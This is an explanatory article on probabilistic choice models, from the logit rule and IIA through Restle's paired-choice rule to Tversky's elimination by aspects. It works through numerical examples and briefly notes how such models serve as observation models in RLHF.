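# Elimination by aspects and similarity-based models of choice

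## Choice probabilities and the logit rule

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky published elimination by aspects, a model of how people choose one option from several. It treats each option as a set of features, which Tversky called aspects. The person picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and eliminates every option that lacks it. They repeat this with other features until one option remains. Options that share many features tend to survive or be eliminated together, so they compete mainly with each other.

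Tversky offered elimination by aspects as an alternative to the logit rule, a simpler model in which each option has a single number and similarity between options has no effect. The logit rule is still the usual model of choice in much of economics, marketing and machine learning, and elimination by aspects is easiest to understand by comparison with it.

### Why choice needs probabilities

People offered the same options twice often choose differently. The simplest theory of choice, in which a person ranks all the options and takes the best one available, doesn't allow for this. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, review the evidence, which goes back to a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee. They repeatedly asked people to accept or refuse simple gambles, varying the sum on offer. If each person had a fixed threshold, acceptance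 would have jumped from never to always at some payoff. Instead, the frequency of acceptance rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, much like the curves psychologists get when they ask people to judge loudness or weight.

Later experimenters presented pairs of gambles twice and found that people changed their choice in about a quarter of the pairs. The gambles in each pair had roughly equal expected value, so the choices were close. John Hey (2001) put 53 participants through the same hundred pairs in five sessions and paid them by the outcomes of the gambles they chose. On average they switched on 11 percent of pairs between the first two sessions and on 9 percent between the last two, and only one person made identical choices throughout the last three. Rieskamp and colleagues point out that some of this switching may be indifference, because Hey did not let participants declare a tie. According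 to the textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), the share of reversals is substantial whether minutes or days separate the trials.

Theorists describe choice with probabilities. A menu is the set of options on offer on one occasion, and the choice probability P(x, A) is the probability that a person who faces the menu A picks option x. The probabilities on any one menu add up to one. A model of choice is mostly a claim about how the probabilities on different menus are related. Five options make 26 different menus of two or more. If the probabilities on different menus were unrelated, a full description of someone's choices would take 49 separate probabilities, and watching that person choose among all five options would not help predict what they would pick if one sold out.

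### The logit rule

The logit rule makes the connection as simple as it could be. Each option x has a fixed positive number v(x), and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total on the menu:

P(x, A) = v(x) / (the sum of v(y) over every option y in A)

Suppose a canteen serves soup, curry and salad, with values 5, 3 and 2. The total is 10, so a customer picks soup with probability 0.5, curry with 0.3 and salad with 0.2. When the salad runs out, the total falls to 8, and the probabilities become 5/8 = 0.625 for soup and 3/8 = 0.375 for curry. Only the ratios of the values matter (50, 30 and 20 would give the same probabilities), so for five options the rule replaces those 49 probabilities with four free numbers.

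Most users of the rule write v(x) as the exponential of a utility, v(x) = exp(u(x)), so that utilities can take any value, positive or negative. In the canteen example, the utilities are about 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Many also multiply the utilities by a positive number β, which sets how strongly choice favors options with higher utility. At β = 2, the canteen's values become 25, 9 and 4, and soup's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. As β approaches zero, all three dishes become equally likely, and as β grows without limit, soup's probability approaches 1.

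The logit rule has several names. Psychologists call it Luce's rule or Luce's choice model, after R. Duncan Luce, who derived it from an axiom in 1959. Economists call it the multinomial logit model. When there are only two options, it is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Machine learning researchers call it softmax, the Boltzmann model or Boltzmann rationality. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring reward.

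### Independence of irrelevant alternatives and order independence

Luce's axiom was a version of what is now the best-known property of the rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA: the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is on the menu. In the canteen the ratio of soup to curry is 5 to 3 with or without salad. The general proof takes one line, because the total cancels:

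P(x, A) / P(y, A) = v(x) / v(y)

Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the rest of A.

IIA also implies the logit rule, provided that no probability is zero. Let v(x) be the ratio of x's probability to that of a fixed option r. Under IIA, this ratio is the same on every menu that contains both options. The ratio of x's probability to y's is then v(x)/v(y) for any pair x and y, which gives the logit rule. IIA and the logit rule are therefore equivalent, so evidence against one is also evidence against the other.

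Deriving the exponential form requires further assumptions. Pitis sets out the argument, which Luce also used. It assumes that the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two utilities, and that the better option is always more likely to be chosen. The soup-to-salad ratio equals the soup-to-curry ratio times the curry-to-salad ratio, while the corresponding differences in utility add. Only an exponential function turns sums into products in this way. The argument needs at least three options, because with only two, many other increasing functions of the difference would also work.

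Pitis stresses that IIA is useful to engineers in practice because a designer can add or remove a system's actions without recalibrating its relative preferences among the rest. Data from a single menu cannot show whether people choose this way, since any set of positive probabilities on one menu fits the logit rule perfectly (take the probabilities themselves as the values). Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, therefore advise researchers to hold a pair of options fixed and vary the other options on the menu.

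Order independence is a weaker condition. It requires only that which of two options people choose more often does not depend on the rest of the menu. If every would-be salad eater switched to soup when the salad ran out, soup would go to 0.7 and curry would stay at 0.3. The ratio would have moved from 1.67 to 2.33, against IIA, but soup would still be ahead. The logit rule satisfies this condition as well, again in one line:

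P(x, A) ≥ P(y, A) exactly when v(x) ≥ v(y), whatever else A contains

Tversky's formal statement of order independence is slightly stronger. It also requires that adding the more popular of two options to a menu leave a third option, already on the menu, with a lower probability than adding the less popular one would. The logit rule meets this requirement too, since a larger v(x) increases the total by which every other option's value is divided. Leaving aside probabilities of 0 and 1, this full form of order independence is equivalent to what Tversky called simple scalability. A model is simply scalable if each option has one number and the probability of choosing it rises with its own number and falls with the numbers of its rivals. The logit rule is one of many formulas that satisfy this definition.

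This makes order independence the more important condition to test. If choices break IIA alone, a different formula might rescue the idea that each option has a single strength. If they break order independence, as experimenters have repeatedly found they can, no formula will. (The names vary, unfortunately. Rieskamp and colleagues use "independence from irrelevant alternatives" for a condition weaker than the ratio rule, so a reader who moves between papers has to check which one is meant.)

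### Random utility

So far the utilities have stood still while the act of choosing was random. A random utility model reverses this. The utilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the person always takes the option that is highest at the moment:

P(x, A) = the probability that U(x) is the largest utility among the options in A

Pitis gives a small numerical example that can be applied to a second canteen. Soup is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, and curry is independently worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Salad is always worth 3, so there are four equally likely states.

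| Soup | Curry | Salad | Choice without salad | Choice with salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | soup | salad |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | curry | curry |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | soup | soup |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | soup | soup |

Without salad, soup has a higher utility than curry in three states out of four, so the ratio of their choice probabilities is 3 to 1. Adding salad lowers the ratio to 2 to 1, because salad has the highest utility only in a state where soup would otherwise have been chosen. This is a valid random utility model with independent utilities, but it violates IIA.

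The four rows of the table could represent three different things. They could be four moods of one customer, whose tastes shift from day to day. They could also be four equally large groups of customers, each with a fixed ranking, in which case no individual chooses randomly and the probabilities describe the population. Or the randomness could reflect the observer's ignorance, because the customer's choice depends on factors, such as the weather, that whoever records the sales doesn't see. The formula is the same in all three cases, but the conclusions one can draw about a person differ. The same sales figures could come from customers who each want curry one day in four or from a population in which a quarter of customers always want it. Repeated choices by the same person help to distinguish these possibilities, and switching rates like Hey's suggest that at least some of the variation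 lies within people.

The logit rule is a random utility model. Economists usually write an option's utility as a fixed part, such as a weighted sum of its price and other attributes, plus a random error. If the errors are independent across options and all follow the Gumbel (or extreme value) distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula exactly. John Yellott showed in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent errors from a common distribution, only the Gumbel distribution gives IIA. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a model in 1927 with normally distributed errors of equal variance. It violates IIA slightly but satisfies order independence, because of any two options, the one with the larger fixed part is more likely to be chosen on every menu that contains both.

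### Why similar options cause trouble

The logit rule's weakness is its assumption that errors are independent. Whatever raises a person's liking for an option on a given day will probably also raise their liking for close substitutes, so the errors of similar options should be correlated. A new option should then draw its choices mostly from the option it resembles. Under the logit rule, it draws from every option in proportion to that option's previous share, regardless of similarity. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, with an example about record albums. Using Thurstone's normal errors does not solve the problem, and neither does any other simply scalable model, because such models treat two options with the same scale value as interchangeable, however much one of them has in common with a third. A solution needs information about which options are alike. Economists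 have mostly added it by sorting options into groups, as in the nested logit model, while Tversky used the features of each option.

### Inferring values from choices

Choice models are also used in value learners, systems that infer what people want from their choices or other behaviour. A value learner needs an observation model, which is the assumed probability of each choice given the person's values. It inverts this model to infer values from choices. Suppose the observation model gives an order of soup probability 0.5 under one hypothesis about a customer's tastes and 0.25 under another. A single order of soup then doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis. If the true probabilities were equal, the order was no evidence for either hypothesis and the odds should not have changed.

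The observation model is usually the logit rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs and a program fits a reward function to their answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann assumption as standard in RLHF, with a fixed β measuring how noisy people's choices are. Choices alone don't determine β, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, a case where the reward is already known.

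*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes a principled case for the logit rule. It starts from a person who settles for an expected reward somewhat below the best available. The Boltzmann distribution is the most spread-out distribution over choices that gives this expected reward, with one value of β for each size of shortfall. The paper presents this as a way to model such a person without adding any other assumption. That claim seems too strong, because the distribution is spread over the options as listed, and listing the same option twice changes the result, so using the list adds an assumption about which options count as distinct.

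The size of the error caused by a wrong observation model is less clear. A learner that fits the logit rule to people who choose by Thurstone's model will get the sizes of the utilities somewhat wrong, but can still put the options in the right order. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) therefore make too strong a general claim in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* when they argue that nobody can infer the correct reward from behaviour alone if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known. Recovering the right order does depend on order independence, however. If the presence of a similar option changes which of two options people choose more often, even the order the learner recovers can depend on the menus it saw.

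## Options as sets of aspects: Restle's model of paired choice

Listing what each option offers is one way to record which options are alike. In 1961 the psychologist Frank Restle proposed a rule that uses such lists to choose between two options. It ignores whatever the two have in common and compares only what is left. Tversky later extended the rule to more than two options as elimination by aspects, which is the same as Restle's rule when there are only two.

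### Aspects and weights

An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as a pool at a hotel. Thresholds turn quantities into aspects. "Costs under 100 dollars" and "costs under 80 dollars" are two aspects, and a room at 70 dollars has both, while a room at 90 has only the first. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats loudness the same way, giving a loud tone all the features of a quieter one plus others. Because an option can only gain from having an aspect, a drawback is expressed as the lack of a desirable one. If a customer dislikes spice, the aspect is "not spicy", and a spicy curry lacks it.

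Each aspect has a positive weight u, proportional to the chance that the person picks it as the next thing to look at. (In the logit formula, u was the utility of a whole option.) The weight of a set of aspects is the sum of their weights, and U(x) is the total weight of option x's aspects.

The list of features for an option contains much less than a person knows about it. Tversky describes the list as the product of an earlier step, in which the person extracts the features that matter for the task. He pointed out that any test of a feature-based theory is therefore also a test of the list, so if the test fails, either the theory or the list may be wrong.

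### Restle's rule

The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* present the rule as a search. The person picks an aspect at random, according to the weights. If only one option has it, the person chooses that option. If both options have it, the person picks again.

Let a be the weight of the aspects that only x has, b the weight of those that only y has, and c the weight of those they share. Write P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x from the menu of x and y. On the first draw x wins with probability a/(a + b + c), and with probability c/(a + b + c) the person is back where they started:

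P(x, y) = a/(a + b + c) + [c/(a + b + c)] × P(x, y)

Solving for P(x, y) removes c:

P(x, y) = a/(a + b) = u(x's own aspects) / [u(x's own aspects) + u(y's own aspects)]

Suppose a canteen serves soup that is hot (weight 3), light (2) and cheap (1), and curry that is hot (3) and filling (4). The aspects only soup has weigh 3 in total and the one only curry has weighs 4, so a customer picks soup with probability 3/7, about 0.43. Serving both dishes cold would not change this probability. If two options share no aspects, a and b are their total weights, and the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model with those totals as the values.

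### Paris, Rome and one dollar

Overlap between options strongly affects choice in an old puzzle. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen described it in 1958 with bundles of goods, and the statistician L. J. Savage had a version in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child still can't decide between a bicycle and the pony, but would immediately pick the bicycle with the bell over the plain one. Tversky retold the story with a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the Paris trip with a small bonus.

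*Heuristic Choice Models* assigns a value of 1000 each to the trips to Paris and Rome, which share no aspects. The trip to Paris plus a dollar has every aspect of the Paris trip and one more of weight 1, for a total of 1001.

| Pair | Weight of own aspects | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Paris or Rome | 1000 and 1000 | 0.5 |
| Paris plus a dollar or Paris | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Paris plus a dollar or Rome | 1001 and 1000 | about 0.5002 |

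(The slides print the last value as .499, but 1001/2001 is slightly more than a half.)

The logit rule cannot produce this pattern. If a person is equally likely to choose Paris or Rome, then v(Paris) = v(Rome), so they must choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome exactly as often as they choose it over Paris alone. Logit never gives a probability of exactly 1, but suppose they choose Paris plus a dollar over Paris 99% of the time. Under logit, they must also choose it over Rome 99% of the time, even though they were evenly split between the two cities without the dollar. Every other simply scalable model has the same problem.

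If utility is a sum over attributes, shared attributes cancel in the logit rule too, because only the difference in utility matters. Cancelling therefore doesn't fully explain how Restle's rule differs from logit. The utility difference is one dollar's worth in both of the last two rows, so logit gives both the same probability. Under Restle's rule, the same difference can have a larger effect on the choice probability in one pair than in another.

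### A difference divided by a distance

A little algebra shows how. The shared weight c is part of both totals, so a − b = U(x) − U(y). Let d(x, y) = a + b, the weight of all the aspects on which the two options differ. Then

P(x, y) = a/(a + b) = 1/2 + (a − b)/[2(a + b)] = 1/2 + [U(x) − U(y)] / [2 d(x, y)]

The dollar is worth 1 in both comparisons, but the model divides this value by a distance of 1 when the alternative is Paris and by a distance of 2001 when the alternative is Rome.

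The quantity d is a distance in the mathematical sense. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero only when the two lists are identical (the formula is then undefined, and the natural convention is a probability of one half). It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), because if only one of x and z has an aspect, y must differ from either x or z on that aspect.

He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study the whole family of models with this form:

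P(x, y) = F([U(x) − U(y)] / d(x, y))

Here U can be any utility function, d any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and F any increasing function with F(−t) = 1 − F(t). Henry Halff proposed this family in 1976. Restle's rule uses F(t) = 1/2 + t/2. Thurstone's model with correlated errors also belongs to the family, with d as the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. So does the nested logit, in which options in the same group are closer together. Ordinary logit is the case where every pair is the same distance apart.

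### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

These models look very different, so it helps to know what they imply about choices. A person with fixed preferences who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. When choices are probabilistic, this requirement has several versions. Suppose someone chooses x over y with probability 0.6, and y over z with probability 0.8.

| Condition | Requirement on P(x, z) | In the example |
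|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least one half | above 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | above the smaller of the other two, unless all three are equal | above 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of the other two | above 0.8 |

The weak and strong requirements become strict inequalities when both given probabilities are above one half, as they are here. Logit satisfies all three conditions. It multiplies the odds, 1.5 and 4, to get odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86.

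Tversky and Edward Russo showed in 1969 that strong transitivity is equivalent to simple scalability for pairs, and the trips violate it. Paris plus a dollar beats Paris with probability 1 and Paris ties with Rome, so strong transitivity requires that Paris plus a dollar beat Rome with probability 1. The probability is only 0.5002, but this satisfies moderate transitivity, which requires only that Paris plus a dollar win more than half the time.

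He and Natenzon prove that a set of paired-choice probabilities fits some moderate utility model if and only if it is moderately transitive. They first show that the model implies moderate transitivity. The utility difference between x and z is the sum of the differences from x to y and from y to z, while the distance from x to z is at most the sum of the two distances. The ratio of utility difference to distance for x and z is therefore at least (sum of differences)/(sum of distances), which always lies between the two separate ratios, so it cannot fall below the smaller one. For the converse, they rank the options to get U, then build distances that reproduce the order of the probabilities and check that the triangle inequality holds.

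Restle's rule is one member of the family, so it implies moderate transitivity, but moderately transitive choices need not follow it. For six options, He and Natenzon construct moderately transitive probabilities that fit no random utility model. Restle's rule is a random utility model, so it cannot produce them.

Data from three experiments fit the moderate condition but violate the strong one. Tversky and Russo showed prison inmates pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. When two rectangles had equal areas, the inmates chose each half the time. They chose a third, slightly larger rectangle 85 percent of the time over the one it resembled in shape and 67 percent of the time over the other. In a later experiment, Caltech students chose a lottery 95 percent of the time over one that was plainly worse, but only 78 percent of the time over a different lottery that they found as attractive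 as the worse one. Female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls preferred call B to A in 63 percent of trials, A to C in 84 percent, and B to C in only 69 percent.

Pooled data of this kind can mislead, though. In an experiment on snacks discussed by Si (2026) in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 percent. These figures could describe one person who finds chocolate hard to compare with fruit. They could equally describe a group of people with fixed rankings, most of whom prefer KitKat to M&M's but who divide over chocolate and fruit. Si gives proportions of four such rankings that match all three figures exactly. Mixed tastes can even break weak transitivity. If three equal groups rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats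 x, each by two to one. The rectangles are less open to this explanation, since judgments of area have a right answer, but a mix of people who overestimate tall shapes and people who overestimate wide ones could still produce a similar pattern.

The moderate condition narrows predictions, as He and Natenzon stress. If x beats y and y beats z 95 percent of the time, the weak condition would allow x to beat z only 51 percent of the time, which is hard to believe. With five options, fewer than one in seventeen of the probability orderings that satisfy weak transitivity also satisfy moderate transitivity. But *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that moderate transitivity alone is not enough to estimate the probabilities in any useful way, whereas strong transitivity is. A forecaster who gives up the strong condition therefore needs some other structure, such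 as a list of aspects.

### Similarity and the contrast model

It is tempting to read d as plain dissimilarity, and to fill it in by asking people how alike two options are. Tversky's later work on similarity suggests that this can go wrong. His contrast model gives the similarity of x to y as

S(x, y) = θ f(shared features) − α f(features only x has) − β f(features only y has)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are non-negative numbers that vary with the task. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive features lower it. Setting θ to 0 and both α and β to 1 turns dissimilarity into the weight of the features that differ, which is d. Tversky credits this measure of psychological distance to Restle as well.

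When θ is positive, adding the same feature to both options makes them more similar in the contrast model but does not change Restle's d or the choice probability. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), in *Comparison and choice*, note this apparent mismatch between judging similarity, where shared properties matter a great deal, and choosing, where they may be irrelevant.

Similarity judgments can also break the triangle inequality, on which moderate transitivity depends. In Tversky's example, adapted from William James, Jamaica is like Cuba (both are in the Caribbean) and Cuba was like Russia (both were communist), but Jamaica is nothing like Russia. If each country has only those features, each with a prominence of 1, then under Restle's measure Jamaica is 1 from Cuba, Cuba is 1 from Russia and Jamaica is 2 from Russia, so the inequality just holds. If shared features also count, at θ =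 0.5, the two short distances shrink to 0.5 each, but the long one stays at 2 because Jamaica and Russia share no features, and the inequality fails. He and Natenzon show that without the triangle inequality only weak transitivity still holds. Ratings of similarity are therefore a poor substitute for d. Ratings of difference may be somewhat better, because people who judge difference give more weight to distinctive features. In one of Tversky's studies, 67 percent of participants rated East and West Germany as more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70 percent of another group rated the two Germanys as more different.

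### Improvements that people fail to notice

The most obvious problem with Restle's rule appears in the middle row of the trips table. Whenever one option has every aspect of another plus something extra, the rule gives it a probability of exactly 1, even if the extra is worth only one cent. But people sometimes choose the worse option even when the better one is obvious, as the Caltech students did about one time in twenty.

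Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, deal with such slips by adding a fixed error rate. In their model, as in Restle's rule, choice depends on the ratio r of the difference in value to the summed differences on separate features. This ratio reaches 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature. For r of zero or more, the better option wins with probability

(1 − κ) − (1/2 − κ)(1 − r)^γ

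where κ is the chance of error when r = 1, and γ bends the curve. With κ = 0 and γ = 1 this reduces to 1/2 + r/2, Restle's rule again. Their participants chose between phone plans on behalf of a hypothetical customer, so each choice had a right answer. When one plan was nearly better on every count, people switched between repeats of the same problem about 5 percent of the time, which corresponds to κ of between 2 and 3 percent if the errors are independent. At the lowest ratios they switched more than four times as often.

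With the error rate, the choice is no longer certain, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because κ is the same whether the advantage is a cent or a thousand dollars. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that dominance is easier to see in some cases than in others, and that their measure leaves this out.

A more direct repair is to assume that a person notices the bonus with probability q, which grows with its size, and otherwise sees two identical trips and picks at random. The person then chooses the better trip with probability 1/2 + q/2. But overlooking small differences can produce cycles of preference. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, demonstrated predictable cycles of this sort. The gambles, as Medin and colleagues describe them, ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. People preferred the larger prize at each step, apparently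 ignoring the small change in probability, but preferred the last gamble to the first, where the change was too large to ignore. No moderate utility model allows such cycles, and neither does Restle's rule, under which people always choose the option with more total weight more than half the time. If such cycles are common, the repair is right and the theory has to give up transitivity.

Another option within Restle's rule is to give every option a small aspect of its own, representing whatever might favour it that day, such as being listed first. If this aspect has weight 1, Paris plus a dollar beats Paris with probability 2/3, and Paris plus a hundred dollars beats it with probability 101/102, while the probability that Paris plus a dollar beats Rome stays at about 0.5002. Small improvements are now easy to miss but large ones are not, and choices remain moderately transitive. The drawback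 is that the added aspect doesn't correspond to any observable feature of the option.

Varying the bonus would help to distinguish these repairs. If the error rate is fixed, the better trip's share of choices stays constant as the bonus grows. If people overlook small bonuses, or if each trip has a private aspect, that share rises from near one half towards 1. Only overlooking small bonuses can lead to cycles.

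The search procedure also needs some repair, because taken literally it predicts that the easy choice will be slow. With 1000 units of shared weight and 1 that differs, a person would draw about a thousand aspects on average before reaching the dollar. But Shubatt and Yang found that people decide faster as r rises, even among problems with the same difference in value. It seems more likely that people set aside what the options share before they start. Restle's formula could then give the right probabilities even if people don't follow his search procedure.

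## How elimination by aspects works

Restle's rule covers only pairs. When a third option is added, a feature that two options share starts to matter because it sets them apart from the third. Elimination by aspects deals with this by testing features one at a time. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, describe a diner who rules out the dishes that cost too much, then the ones with meat, then looks for pasta, and ends up with mushroom ravioli. On another evening, the same diner might think of pasta first and never consider the price. Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, called the process covert, meaning that it happens in the person's head and an observer sees only the final choice.

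### The procedure

Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, write the model as an algorithm that takes a menu, a list of aspects for each option and a weight for each aspect.

1. Find the useful tests, meaning the aspects that at least one remaining option has and at least one lacks.
2. Pick one of these at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all the useful tests.
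3. Drop every option that lacks it.
4. If one option is left, choose it. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Each round removes at least one option, so a menu of five takes at most four tests. If the remaining options have the same aspects, no test can separate them, and Tomlinson and Benson assume that the person picks among them with equal probability.

The set of useful tests changes as the menu shrinks. Once the diner has dropped every dish with meat, "no meat" cannot separate the dishes that remain. If all the pasta dishes contained meat, "pasta" cannot separate them either, because no pasta dishes are left.

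### The recursive formula

After the first test, the person faces a smaller menu and carries on in the same way. The probability of choosing x from a menu A therefore depends on the probabilities of choosing x from smaller menus:

P(x, A) = [the sum of u(α) × P(x, A_α) over every useful test α that x passes] / [the sum of u(β) over every useful test β]

Here α and β stand for aspects, u(α) is the weight of aspect α, and A_α is the set of options in A that have α. Dividing u(α) by the denominator gives the probability that the person selects α first. P(x, A_α) is the probability that the person then chooses x from the options that remain. Aspects that x lacks add nothing to the numerator, because selecting one of them eliminates x. The calculation stops when x is the only option left, where P(x, {x}) = 1.

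### Aspects that drop out

The algorithm ignores aspects that every remaining option has, but including them would not change the choice probabilities. Testing one would eliminate nothing and leave the person with the same options, so its weight cancels, as shared weight does in Restle's rule. With three or more options, though, an aspect cancels only if all of them share it. An aspect shared by two of three options counts in the first round, and cancels in the second only if those two are the options that remain.

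Batley and Daly (2006) give another simplification in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models of choice*. If two aspects belong to exactly the same options, they act as one aspect with their combined weight, because selecting either leaves the same options. If every car with leather seats also has a quiet cabin, and vice versa, a modeller can list the two separately or as a single aspect, "comfortable".

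Batley and Daly suggest representing a numerical attribute such as price as a series of thresholds, each with its own weight. Suppose three hotel rooms cost 70, 90 and 120 dollars, and a traveller gives "under 80 dollars" a weight of 2 and "under 100 dollars" a weight of 3. On price, the cheapest room then has an advantage of 2 over the middle one and 5 over the most expensive. Each advantage is the total weight of the thresholds between the two prices, so a modeller can represent someone who cares a lot about staying under 100 dollars but not much about further savings.

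Thresholds also make options with close prices similar, because such options pass most of the same tests. The two cheaper rooms both pass "under 100 dollars", so a traveller who selects that test keeps them and drops the third room. However, thresholds lose some detail about price. Rooms at 81 and 99 dollars count as equally cheap here unless the modeller adds a threshold between them.

### Three options

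With three options x, y and z, there are only six kinds of useful aspect: those that a single option has and those that exactly two have. Write u_x for the total weight of the aspects that only x has, u_xy for those that x and y share but z lacks, and so on. Let K be the sum of all six weights. Then

P(x, {x, y, z}) = [u_x + u_xy × P(x, {x, y}) + u_xz × P(x, {x, z})] / K

If the first test is one of x's own aspects, x wins at once. If it is an aspect that x shares with y, then z is out and x still has to beat y. If it is one that x shares with z, x still has to beat z. The probability for a pair is

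P(x, {x, y}) = (u_x + u_xz) / (u_x + u_xz + u_y + u_yz)

The weight u_xz is here because z is off the menu, so an aspect that x shared with z now belongs to x alone.

*Heuristic Choice Models* applies these formulas to two luxury cars, a Lexus (L) and an Infiniti (I), and an economy car, a Ford Focus (F). The luxury cars share quality features with a weight of 10 and style features with a weight of 3, for a total of 13. L also has its own style features with a weight of 1, and I has its own with a weight of 2. F has economy features with a weight of 12. All three cars share other features with a combined weight of 3, which cancel out.

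In pairs, F loses to both luxury cars:

- P(L, {L, F}) = (13 + 1)/(13 + 1 + 12) = 14/26 = .54, which leaves F with .46
- P(I, {I, F}) = (13 + 2)/(13 + 2 + 12) = 15/27 = .56, which leaves F with .44
- P(L, {L, I}) = 1/(1 + 2) = .33, which leaves I with .67

When all three are on offer, the useful tests have a total weight of 13 + 1 + 2 + 12 = 28.

| First test | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
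| Shared luxury features | 13/28 = .46 | F is out; L then wins with probability 1/3 and I with 2/3 |
| L's own style features | 1/28 = .04 | L wins |
| I's own style features | 2/28 = .07 | I wins |
| F's economy features | 12/28 = .43 | F wins |

Adding up the ways in which each car can win gives

- P(L) = (1 + 13 × 1/3)/28 = .19
- P(I) = (2 + 13 × 2/3)/28 = .38
- P(F) = 12/28 = .43

When buyers choose between F and either rival alone, they choose F less often, yet they choose it most often from all three. This violates order independence, so no simply scalable model, including the logit rule, can reproduce it. A logit rule that fits the two pairs involving F exactly has values of 14 for L, 15 for I and 12 for F. Dividing each value by their total of 41 gives the rule's predicted choice probabilities for the three cars.

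| Car | Elimination by aspects | Logit fitted to the pairs with F |
|---|---|---|
| L | .19 | .34 |
| I | .38 | .37 |
| F | .43 | .29 |

The two models give similar predictions for I but very different ones for F and L. Suppose a dealer sells only I and F, then adds L. Under elimination by aspects, F's share barely moves, from .44 to .43, and nearly all of L's buyers would otherwise have bought I. Under logit, F's share falls from .44 to .29. The fitted logit rule is also wrong about the choice between L and I. Its values of 14 and 15 make L and I almost equally popular, but buyers in the example prefer I by two to one.

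The reversal occurs only when F's economy features weigh between about 10.7 and 14, because F needs more than 10.7 to come first among the three and less than 14 to lose both pairs. Outside that range there is no reversal, but L still takes most of its buyers from I.

### Logit and Restle's rule as special cases

If no two options share an aspect, the first test leaves only one option. Every P(x, A_α) on the top line of the recursive formula is then 1, and the formula becomes

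P(x, A) = (the total weight of x's aspects) / (the total weight of the aspects of every option in A)

This is the logit rule, with total weights as the values. Tomlinson and Benson use this to show that elimination by aspects can reproduce any logit model if each option has a single aspect of its own, with a weight equal to the exponential of the option's utility. Aspects that all the options share would make no difference, since they cancel. Logit fails only when some options share aspects that others lack.

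With two options, every useful aspect belongs to only one of them, so the first test again determines the choice and the formula becomes Restle's rule.

The same rule for pairs can give different predictions for three options. *Heuristic Choice Models* describes Restle's own extension, a tournament in which a person compares two options, keeps the winner and compares it with the next. If L and I meet first, F has to win only one comparison, which it does with probability .45. If F is in the opening pair, it has to win twice, which it does with probability .21. Averaged over the three possible opening pairs, F gets .29 and I gets .45, so F no longer comes first. F does better under elimination by aspects because selecting an economy feature removes both luxury cars at once, whereas in the tournament F usually has to beat them separately.

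### A state of mind

In a passage that Kohli and Jedidi quote, Tversky described a sequence of aspects as a "state of mind" that leads to a single choice. In his view, the choice is fully determined at any one moment, and it looks random because people are in different states of mind at different times. The algorithm, however, reads as though the person made a new random draw at every step.

On this reading, a person ranks all the aspects by importance before choosing. They go down the ranking, skip any aspect that doesn't separate the remaining options, and stop when one option is left. The ranking stays fixed during the choice but can change before the next one. Kohli and Jedidi object to independent draws at each step because a low price could then go from the least important aspect to the most important within a single choice.

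Both accounts give the same probabilities if the order comes from drawing aspects one at a time by weight, without putting any back. Skipping an aspect doesn't affect the relative chances of the ones that follow, so it makes no difference whether the person draws the whole order in advance or only as much as they need. Kohli and Jedidi derive the same orders by giving each aspect a random utility. The four groups of features in the car example have 24 possible orders. F wins in the six that begin with economy, and L and I win in nine each. F is still the most likely choice because the orders are not equally likely.

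States of mind also explain why F can lose to each luxury car in a pair and still come first among all three. F loses to L in 54 percent of states and to I in 56 percent, but these are mostly the same states, the ones in which luxury ranks above economy. Both luxury cars beat F in 52 percent of states. F beats both of them in 43 percent, and it wins in all of those states when the three cars are offered together. L and I split the other 57 percent.

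Questions asked in quick succession might show whether people have a fixed order in mind during each choice, which choices on separate occasions cannot show. Suppose an experimenter asks someone to choose between L and F, and straight afterwards between I and F. The answers should agree (a luxury car both times, or F both times) in about 95 percent of cases if the same state of mind lasts through both questions, but in only about 50 percent if each question calls up a new one.

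### Putting the most important test first

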